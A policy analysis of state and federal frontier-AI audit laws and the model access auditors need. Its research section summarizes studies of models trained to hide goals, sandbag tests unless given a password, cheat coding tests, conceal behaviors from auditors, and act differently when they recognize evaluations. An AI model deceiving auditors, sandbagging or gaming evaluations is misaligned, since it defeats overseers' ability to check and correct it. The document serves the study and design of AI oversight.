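Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if they fail to have an audit, don't follow their own framework, leave an incident unreported or make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company at the threshold and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports may also become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. This risk probably gives developers more reason than the fines do to fix problems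 before the auditor arrives, but also more reason to redact heavily.

Illinois's SB 315 also lets a developer comply by following future federal rules, but only if the state agency has recognized those rules as equivalent and they require independent audits. Congress could still override the state law altogether.

When the laws of California and New York differed, Illinois legislators generally chose the stricter version, DLA Piper found.

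| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
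| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

### A score of 40 and a line at 50

A hypothetical example shows what the Illinois audit covers. Suppose a developer has a test of 100 questions about making biological weapons. In its safety framework, the developer promises extra safeguards, such as stricter filters and identity checks for users, for any model that scores above 50. A new model scores 40, so the developer releases it without the extra safeguards.

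A compliance auditor checks whether staff ran the test on the version the company released, whether the logs support the score of 40, and whether the right people approved the release. If all three are true, the company passes, and the auditor has no reason to ask why the threshold is 50.

These checks can still expose serious misconduct that someone reading only the company's transparency report would not notice. For example, staff might have tested an earlier and weaker version, skipped the test to meet a deadline, or reported 40 when the logged result was 54.

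An adequacy assessor would also ask whether 50 was a defensible threshold. Suppose trained biologists average 35 on the same questions. The model, which scored 40, already beats the typical expert, so a threshold of 50 looks far too high unless the company can show that the test measures something of little use to an attacker.

The assessor would also ask how the company arrived at 40. Perhaps the model refused to answer 20 of the 100 questions and staff marked every refusal as wrong. It would then have answered half of the other 80 correctly. If it would be equally accurate on the refused questions, an attacker who got around the refusals would have a model that scores about 50.

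Chance matters as well. If the 100 questions are a random sample of those the company could have asked, the standard error of the score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

The usual 95 percent margin is about twice that, so the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 50. To be confident of staying below 50, a company would need to use more questions or set a lower threshold.

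But an adequacy assessment can go wrong in ways a compliance audit is less likely to. Another competent assessor might argue that answering questions is a long way from making a weapon, and that the company's line is too cautious. A developer could reasonably object to a fine that depended on which of the two assessors it had hired. This is the main reason to start with compliance. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defends the Illinois audit as relatively modest because safety benchmarks remain contested. An assessor who judges only the written framework can also approve an excellent plan without noticing that the developer ignores it.

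A developer can also raise its threshold before release, for example to 60 if its next model scores 55. SB 315 requires the developer to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A compliance auditor can confirm that it did so, but whether the justification is good is a question of adequacy.

Vague promises are even harder to audit. If the framework had promised "appropriate safeguards" for "concerning" scores, the auditor would have had no threshold to compare with the 40. NYU Stern found such commitments in several companies' frameworks, including a statement that the company "may" seek outside expert input. The audit clause dropped from SB 53 would have required auditors to report such passages. SB 315 does not require this, although auditors could raise the problem in their recommendations.

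An ambitious auditor could interpret the Illinois law more broadly. The audit covers compliance with the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who learned that staff had marked refusals as wrong answers might conclude that the published score of 40 misled readers. The required assessment of internal controls also leaves room for judgment. However, an audit firm that wants the client to rehire it next year has a reason to interpret its job narrowly.

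Anthropic has proposed a way to assess adequacy without first settling every standard. Its June 2026 policy framework, as summarized in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would require an independent evaluator to review a developer's risk report and publish any disagreement with its main claims. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted report and the most capable models, and would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. In the example, the evaluator could write that 50 was too high and explain why, and the developer could reply. Publishing the disagreement would be useful even if nobody were fined. In Congress, one draft bill would have federally licensed IVOs assess both compliance and adequacy.

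### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). AB 1405 regulates AI auditors and SB 813 provides for standards they can apply, but neither law requires developers to have an audit.

California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, according to the Transparency Coalition, prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. If the ban covers audits under other states' laws, a firm that audits a San Francisco developer under Illinois law may have to register in California.

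The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analyzes an earlier version of the bill that shows the kind of conduct rules its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had in mind. Auditors would have had to publish their procedures and keep records for ten years. They could not have knowingly made material misrepresentations or had a financial interest in a client beyond the audit fee. An auditor could not have taken a job with a client within 12 months of the audit, or audited a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. Anyone could have reported an auditor's misconduct to the state.

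SB 813 is more ambitious. The version that the Assembly committee analyzed in July 2026 would have the state publish two tiers of standards. Auditors would use a minimum compliance standard to check whether a system meets existing California law, and an advanced safety standard to judge whether it goes substantially further. Applying the advanced standard would be an adequacy assessment, because it includes judging whether the measures against foreseeable risks are adequate and whether the remaining risk is appropriate. Auditors who showed the necessary expertise would earn the title of independent verification organization (IVO).

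The advanced tier would be voluntary, so developers need an incentive to submit to it. The 2025 version of SB 813 offered a strong one. If a state-designated private body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that the developer was not liable for harm the model caused, unless the other side proved otherwise. By July 2026, the bill provided only that an audit would be relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case. This makes certification less attractive, but it also removes much of the incentive to seek a lenient certifier.

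The July version assigned a new seven-member commission to write the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to cover fields from healthcare to transportation. It also objected that it was unclear whether the standards would go through the normal procedure for regulations, with public comment and judicial review. According to the Transparency Coalition, the signed law has the state's Government Operations Agency convene working groups to write standards and procedures for IVOs.

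California legislators chose to regulate auditors first because their attempts to require audits kept failing. The Assembly committee found that legislators had removed audit clauses from SB 53 and from bills on healthcare AI and companion chatbots, and that Newsom had vetoed another chatbot bill. As of July 2026, no AI audit mandate had become law, although three were pending. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards.

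Its evidence for this was a letter from four trade associations saying that auditors should have certification, face legal consequences for misconduct, keep clients' secrets and follow clear standards. But the letter opposed AB 1405, a bill that would have established some of these requirements. The Business Software Alliance had concerns about any legislation that would create an audit regime for private companies' AI, and preferred that companies assess the impact of their own systems. Some opponents might therefore resist outside audits even if the missing rules were in place.

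### Who pays, and who is qualified

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. SB 315 forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. It has no equivalent of the 12-month employment rule in California's draft, so an auditor could sign a favorable report and join the developer a month later.

Auditors' independence is harder to protect when they have few potential clients. MultiState named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as examples of companies the original RAISE Act would cover. If a firm audited two of those five for equal fees, losing one would cost it half its income from frontier audits, so its staff could feel pressure to keep both clients happy even without a bribe or explicit threat.

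Anthropic's framework suggests paying evaluators from government funds or a pool of money so that they do not depend financially on any one developer. Illinois already divides the cost of administering SB 315 among large developers. It could collect audit fees in the same way and let the state agency assign the auditors, but that would take a new law.

Stricter conflict rules would also shrink an already small pool of potential auditors. People who understand frontier models well enough to audit one have often worked for a developer or may want to work for one. The four trade associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", with too few resources for complex audits and no comprehensive standards. Opponents of SB 315 also argued that it was too early to require audits when there were no certified auditors or established methods.

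NYU Stern replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that the mandate will encourage firms to enter the field. There could plausibly be enough auditors. With so few large developers, Illinois may need only five or ten audits a year, which a handful of firms could carry out.

SB 315 tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the profession has not yet agreed on any for frontier AI safety. NYU Stern suggests that the state agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. In a 2024 report that the California Senate committee quotes, the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised auditors to show their work when they lack consensus standards. SB 315 partly follows that advice by requiring auditors to describe their methods, though a developer may be able to redact some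 of the description.

TechNet, which opposed SB 813, fears that states will adopt incompatible best practices. It points to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut. Virginia has also started to study licensing. This concern is more persuasive for advanced safety standards than for the Illinois audit. A developer can use much the same safety framework in California, New York and Illinois, and an auditor can check the company against that one document. But if two states set their own standards for a good framework, they could require different things.

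Supporters of mandatory audits often cite financial auditing. Bauer-Kahan argued that independent audits could improve transparency and reduce risk in AI, as they do in capital markets. The Transparency Coalition adds that an auditor's reputation is at stake, citing the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. This example only partly supports the argument, because the risk of ruin was real but did not stop Andersen from approving the books.

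The comparison also leaves out who writes the rules. An accountant checks a company's figures against standards that other people set, but an Illinois auditor will largely check a developer against a framework the developer wrote.

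## How much of a model an auditor needs to see

Illinois's SB 315 doesn't specify whether auditors may run a developer's model or examine its weights and activations. Auditors and developers will have to settle that, and until recently they had little evidence to guide them. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments in which auditors with different kinds of access look for a problem deliberately planted in a model. The results favor giving auditors much more than the ability to chat with a model. But deeper access has sometimes made no difference or misled them, and its value depends heavily on what they are trying to find out.

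### Two positions from 2024

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access to examine a model rigorously. Stephen Casper later co-wrote Charnock and colleagues' scheme of access grades and Brundage and colleagues' audit proposal, so much of the case for deep access comes from an overlapping group of researchers.

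*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, because it provides concrete evidence about the system being audited, works whatever the system's internal design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Its claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice now looks too strong, because a developer can tamper with the answers it passes on and a model can behave differently when it recognizes a test. But Cen and Alur left open when auditors need more access, so the two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest.

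### Searching for planted problems

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential early experiment called an auditing game. The researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and then trained it to conceal this goal. Four teams that did not know the goal tried to discover it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho note that access to the model's weights and training data led to success, whereas the team that could only query the model through a programming interface failed (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

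The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it is weak evidence that access to weights in particular helps auditors. Only one team worked without the weights, and that team also lacked the training data, where an auditor may find traces of a hidden goal without examining the model's activations.

A harder game followed in December 2025, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors can catch sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag, but some had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that could arouse false suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models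 were sandbagging, and could question them and read their activations.

The auditors judged only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. In a second phase, with another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, one fewer than if they had called all five honest without testing them.

Questioning failed largely because the first team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Tools that read activations did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them.

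Fine-tuning was the most useful technique. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagging model recovered its full ability. Honest models sometimes improved too, so the auditors could not treat a higher score as proof of sandbagging. Many audits don't need that proof. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could help build a biological weapon needs the highest score the model can reach more than the reason it scored lower before. The fine-tuning result may be the best experimental argument for access that goes beyond queries, although Taylor and colleagues warn that a model whose abilities are locked behind a password may be easier to restore than one that hides its abilities in pursuit of its own goals. The study also had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a trial game, which is too few to estimate how often auditors would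 succeed.

AuditBench offers a much larger sample. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the hidden behavior at the end of each attempt.

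The agent identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without access to the model's internals. It had a second AI model write many varied openings, which the model continued as raw text, without the usual chat format. The next best tools, at 53.2 and 51.6 percent, also needed no access to internals. One had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other supplied the first words of the model's reply.

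White-box tools helped the agent on some models and hurt it on others. On models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did three to four points worse with the tools than with chat alone. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3 percent because models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

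Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent, because a tool can expose a good clue that the investigator ignores or misreads. In one case, a model's hidden behavior was to cheat on impossible coding tasks by writing in the expected test results. A tool detected that the model was processing the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent or an experienced human might have made the connection. The planted behaviors were also narrow additions to a single base model, and harmful tendencies that arise in ordinary training could be harder to find.

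The most practical finding for legislators is that black-box access can mean very different things. An ordinary chat window does not let users remove the chat format or write part of the model's reply. A law that gave auditors the same access as customers could therefore deny them the three best tools in the experiment, even though none of those tools exposes the model's internals.

White-box tools have also improved. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description alone, so the two do well only if the description carries information about the activation. In an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the alternatives and could succeed without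 the training data. This result partly addresses the doubt about the 2025 game. But the training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

### Trading access against data and computing power

Tests with planted problems can show that one tool works better than another, but a legislator also needs to know how much an additional degree of access helps an auditor. Goyal and colleagues studied this by jointly varying how far into the model an auditor could see, how much data the auditor collected from it, and how much computing power the auditor had.

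The researchers use a probe, a small neural network that learns to do one audit task, as their auditor. They start with models for which they already know the right answer. They train the probe on examples that include only what an auditor with a given level of access would see, then test it on new ones. They repeat this for every combination of access, data and probe size. If a probe with little access and plenty of data does as well as one with more access and less data, an auditor could accept more data in place of the extra access.

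At the lowest access level, the probe uses only the model's answer. The next level adds a numerical score or word probabilities, and the higher levels add activations from the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output.

The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which sort cases into two categories, and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and among the larger probes, additional queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

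Simple statistics explains most of this. Suppose a hiring model recommends 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, a gap of 0.15. An auditor who submits 50 applications from each group and compares the averages has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.10,

so the apparent gap could easily be chance. With 5,000 applications from each group, the error falls to about 0.01. Activations add little because the gap is a property of the outputs, and the auditor can see those already.

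For the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A lie detector gives every reply a suspicion score, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.1, there are four pairs of a lie and an honest reply. The detector ranks every pair correctly except 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

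In the second task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. In the hiring example, the auditor would ask about one applicant and get the decision on a similar applicant whom the model had treated differently. With only the yes-or-no decision, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how much data or computing power it had. On average, the model's numerical score then added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably keeps information about the applicant that later layers lose, because it is closest to the input.

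This is strong evidence against relying on answers that a company relays, but those gains bring the average AUROC to only about 0.69. The experiment also assumes that the developer passes on real activations from the substituted input. A company willing to fake answers might also fake activations, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder. An auditor who can query the model without going through the company's staff would be less exposed to either kind of faking.

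The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. The models judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and judged the same statement correctly without that instruction. They gave the probe the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

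With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.90, meaning it ranked 10 percent of pairs wrongly. With one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Thirty times as much data therefore almost made up for the missing layer, but the best result needed both. Each further layer added at most 0.01, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

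These averages hide large differences between models. From the reply text alone, the probe reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model. Mistral's was also the only model for which more data could make up for missing hidden layers. If legislators based an access rule on tests of Gemma, auditors of another model might get too little access.

Even a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would give an auditor many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose it catches 90 percent of lies and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest replies, and one reply in a thousand is a lie. Among 100,000 replies, it would catch 90 of the 100 lies but also flag 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged replies would be lies. The auditor could use the detector to decide which replies to read, but could not accuse a developer based on its scores.

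The greater problem is that the probes transferred poorly to other kinds of lies. The researchers tested them on models that denied knowing something when a user stated a harmful purpose, changed an answer under similar pressure, or misdescribed themselves. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For changed answers it was about 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More training data usually made transfer slightly worse, and for changed answers, so did access to hidden layers. A plausible reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognize the effects of being instructed to lie, and there is no such instruction when a model lies for another reason.

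There are other reasons not to write these numbers into a law. The classifiers in the first two tasks are tiny synthetic models with five inputs, and the language models are open-weight ones tested on a benchmark, well behind the systems that frontier developers now sell. The 3,000 transcripts were already labelled, but an auditor of a secret model would first have to work out which of its replies were lies. Other detection methods might also do better with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to fine-tuning, training data or internal records, so the diminishing returns they found apply to additional hidden layers and not to the kind of access that proved most useful against sandbagging.

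Their policy conclusion still holds despite these limits. They recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. If a company refuses to share activations, the auditor can then ask for more queries instead, and can tell from experiments like these when more queries would not make up for the missing activations.

### Tests that models recognize

Behavioral audits depend on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

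A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally, so the important question is whether the suspicion changes what it does. Anthropic examined this with tools that read the model's activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. The post objects that Anthropic published little about how the choices changed. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the model behaves better in tests than it does elsewhere.

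An auditor with black-box access might not notice that a model suspects it is being tested, because the model need not mention it. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model appeared to believe it was in a test but did not say so. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be monitored.

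This makes access to activations more valuable, but the tools for interpreting them also have limits. Lindsey's team at Anthropic announced on 3 December that it was prioritizing safety work with near- or medium-term results over its long-standing goal of fully explaining how models work. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier. Both teams have complete access to their employers' models, so giving an outside auditor the same access would not by itself solve the problem.

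AISI interviewed 25 experts for a report published in May 2026, and they disagreed about how much auditors can learn about a model by tempting it to misbehave in a staged test. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that existing methods largely work for today's systems but depend on conditions that are likely to weaken, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate. That is a reason to let auditors use both behavioral tests and white-box tools, which examine a model's internals. A model that detects a test can behave better than it otherwise would, and a white-box tool can misidentify a harmless habit as deception, so a finding supported by both methods deserves more confidence than one supported by either alone.

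### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues link the confidence an auditor can claim to the access the auditor has. Their four AI Assurance Levels are cumulative. At each higher level, the auditor has more time and information and relies less on what the company says about itself.

| Level | Usual length | Access | What an auditor can detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; word probabilities and written reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | $300,000–$600,000 |
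| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; safety documents; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Several million dollars a year |
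| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks of computing hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. They recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

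Level 2 mostly adds records and conversations to what an auditor gets at level 1. The developer in the earlier example logged a score of 54 on its weapons test and published 40. An auditor would catch this by reading the log or rerunning the test, and activations would add nothing. Level 2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they are examining is the one the public uses. They also use model internals to look for sandbagging, though Taylor and colleagues found that detecting it is far from a solved problem.

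White-box access to every model becomes standard only at level 3, and even then a very skeptical outsider would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high. To rule out a determined deception, auditors need to know about every model and every large training run, because complete access to one model's weights cannot reveal a second model that the company has hidden.

### Writing an access clause

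A drafter should avoid defining access with terms like "black-box" and "grey-box", because researchers use them differently. Brundage and colleagues list word probabilities under black-box access at level 1, while Charnock and colleagues classify them as grey-box. A statute that promised auditors "black-box access" would therefore invite a dispute about what it included. It would be safer to name the question the audit must answer and list what the auditor needs to answer it. The experiments support something like the following.

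| Question for the auditor | Access to require |
|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its safety framework? | Test logs, decision records and staff interviews; the ability to repeat a sample of tests on the released version |
| Does the system treat groups of people differently? | Many queries and enough computing power to analyze them |
| What is the most harm the model could help someone do? | A version without refusals or filters; permission to fine-tune it on the test tasks |
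| Does the model have hidden goals or deceive its users? | Queries with full control over the format; activations; training data where possible |
| Is the developer passing on genuine answers? | A way to run the model without the developer's involvement; activations from several layers |

The first row is probably enough for the compliance audit in Illinois. An assessment of whether a developer's safeguards against biological weapons are adequate would also need the third row. Reserving the most sensitive access for audits that need it should make the arrangement easier to defend against objections about secrecy. The European Union's AI Act follows a related principle, starting with documents and allowing access to code only if needed.

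The table belongs in regulations or official guidance that an agency can revise, because better tools could change the entries within a year. The statute could set a general duty for developers to provide the access, data, computing power and time reasonably necessary to answer the stated question. If a developer refused one kind of access, it would have to give written reasons and offer a substitute, and the auditor would decide whether the substitute was good enough.

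The statute should also require the auditor to publish what access it had, for how long, and which conclusions that access could not support. An auditor that had only queried a model could then report that it found no sign of a hidden goal, but could not certify that the model had none.

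## The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress: scrutiny that rises with company size

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would entitle outside assessors to access unredacted records, staff and systems, at least at the largest developers. It would also have them judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, which Illinois's auditors mostly do not have to do.

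Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party. They had released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the same day, with no further action by early September. In October, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) still described it as the main AI safety bill before Congress. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

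### Three tiers of developer

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on the revenue and AI spending of a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. Companies in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

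| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use |
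| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for continuing assessment |

The June draft set a single revenue threshold of $500 million a year for its main duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In a statement in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte presents the new tiers as a way to focus on the largest developers and most advanced models.

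The tiers keep costs roughly in proportion to AI spending. A company that just qualifies as large spends about $333 million a year on AI. If its compliance audit cost $300,000 to $600,000, as Brundage and colleagues estimate for their most basic level, it would add 0.1 to 0.2 percent to that spending. A company that just qualifies as very large spends about $3.3 billion a year, so a $5 million assessment would also add about 0.15 percent. Staff time and delays would increase both figures.

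The middle tier also covers some well-funded laboratories that the state laws mostly miss. A company with $30 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years is far below the $500 million revenue threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would still require it to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor.

But a company must exceed both amounts to move up a tier. A developer could spend $20 billion on AI, sell almost nothing and remain in the lowest tier. This is odd for a bill that covers risks from internal use, because a laboratory that reserves its best model for speeding up its own research may have little revenue. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would administer most of the Act, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law if smaller models became dangerous.

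In the lowest tier, a transparency report may reveal little. It must describe any catastrophic-risk assessments the developer made under its safety framework, but a developer in this tier doesn't need a framework. The developer could truthfully publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and report no assessments.

The bill goes beyond disclosure for large developers. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, then review them every year. This baseline standard addresses the complaint that California's SB 53 lets a company publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing. Its effect would depend on the official who writes the requirements.

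The yearly audit closely follows Illinois's SB 315, including the developer's right to forbid note-taking, but the federal bill expressly lists "personnel" and "systems" among the things an auditor may need to see. An auditor who wanted to rerun a test on the model would therefore have a stronger case, although the developer could still argue that the test was not "reasonably necessary".

The incident rules are broader than California's. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so the government would learn about more near misses.

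### One assessment cycle

A very large developer would choose and hire its own IVO from those the Under Secretary has licensed. An applicant for a license must submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would check that a developer had fixed a problem. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. An IVO may hire specialists, such as biologists, but remains responsible for their work.

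The developer must give the IVO unredacted materials and access to systems and staff on request. The developer can impose security rules, but they must be narrowly tailored to protecting secrets, and the IVO's report must describe any material limits on its access. The IVO must report at least every six months and can choose to report more often.

The developer in the earlier example adds safeguards only to models scoring above 50 on its biological weapons test. Its IVO might find that limit too high, because trained biologists average 35, and recommend a limit of 30 and stricter filters.

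1. On 1 March, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate changes before the government sees it.
2. By 15 March, the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do. It agrees to add the filters but keeps the limit at 50.
3. By 22 March, the IVO must give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. It concludes that it is not.
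4. By 31 March, the developer must send the Under Secretary its framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The Act itself does not then require the developer to lower the limit. It requires the Under Secretary to make rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but its fines are for failing to hire, inform or answer the IVO, and it lists none for rejecting the IVO's advice. A developer that refused would mainly risk damage to its reputation and lawsuits in which the IVO's opinion became evidence. If the developer did write the new limit into its framework, it would have to comply, because the bill penalizes large developers that do not follow their own frameworks.

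If an IVO learned between regular reports that its earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or to check whether another assessor would reach the same result.

If the IVO finds inadequate safeguards that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step if the danger was too urgent.

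A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it based on new findings. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If the model earned $1 billion a month, a 45-day suspension could cost the developer about $1.5 billion in revenue before a judge considered whether the Secretary was right about the danger.

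The definition of an emergency gives the Secretary more latitude. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of a disaster that may be far off.

The bill also limits executive power by making this procedure the only way the President or any federal agency could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any attempt to bypass the procedure.

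### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO must judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The threshold for catastrophe is much the same as in SB 53 (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). The harm counts only if the model contributes to it in specified ways, including giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack with little human oversight, and evading human control.

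One way to read the standard is as a comparison of expected values. If B is the expected benefit over a period, p the probability of a catastrophe in that period and L the loss it would cause, the model passes when

B > p × L.

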